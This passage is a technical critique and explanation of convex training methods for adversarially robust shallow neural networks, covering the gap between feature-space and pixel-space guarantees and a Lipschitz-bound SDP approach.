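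None of these figures is a certificate for an image. The convex programs protect against changes to the features that the fixed layers output, but the attacks change pixels, and the method does not bound how far a small change in the pixels can move the features. The ReLU program used an $\ell_1$ ball of radius 40 in feature space, which has no direct relation to a pixel radius of 8/255. Both networks were also trained with Adam, a gradient method, so the reported polynomial network may not be the exact optimum of its SDP.

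The attacks may also have been weak. The paper does not name the attack used for this table, but multi-step attacks of size 8/255 usually reduce an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to nearly zero. Such a model kept 17% accuracy here, so the attack was probably single-step. Sharpness-aware minimization is also a weak baseline because it is not designed to resist changes to the input. A comparison with PGD training under a stronger attack would test the method better.

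### Starting from a trained network

*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, from June 2026, points out that the ReLU program's solution can be much worse in practice than the one gradient descent finds if the patterns are badly chosen. Taking the patterns from a trained network helps. However, the usual program allows each pattern both a positive and a negative output weight, so the new network may have twice as many neurons, and any improvement may come from its larger size.

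The paper replaces the ball around each data point with a penalty on a Lipschitz bound $L$, which limits how fast the output can change anywhere. Let the rows of $U$ be the hidden weights without their biases, let $\alpha$ be the vector of output weights, and let $T$ be a diagonal matrix with no negative entries. If

$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I & U^\top T & 0\\ TU & -2T & \alpha\\ 0 & \alpha^\top & -1\end{pmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

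meaning that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue, then $L = \sqrt\rho$ is a valid bound. For a single neuron, $T = \alpha^2$ gives the exact value $L = |\alpha|\,\|u\|_2$.

Training with this penalty is nonconvex because $T$ multiplies $U$ and, in the prediction, the output weights multiply the hidden weights. The method fixes $T$, the output weights and the activation patterns at their values in a trained network, which leaves a convex problem in the hidden weights and $\rho$. The starting network is feasible for this problem, so the solution has at least as good an objective with the same number of neurons. Repeating the step with updated patterns and weights never makes the objective worse.

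This guarantee is relative to the starting network, so the result may still be far from the best possible one. But a Lipschitz bound holds for test inputs as well as training inputs. If a classifier's score is 1 and $L = 4$, no perturbation shorter than $0.25$ can change the sign. The paper's experiments use regression instead, where the bound limits how far the prediction can move, and they measure robustness with PGD attacks. On some data sets, the new networks were both more accurate and more robust than those from existing methods.
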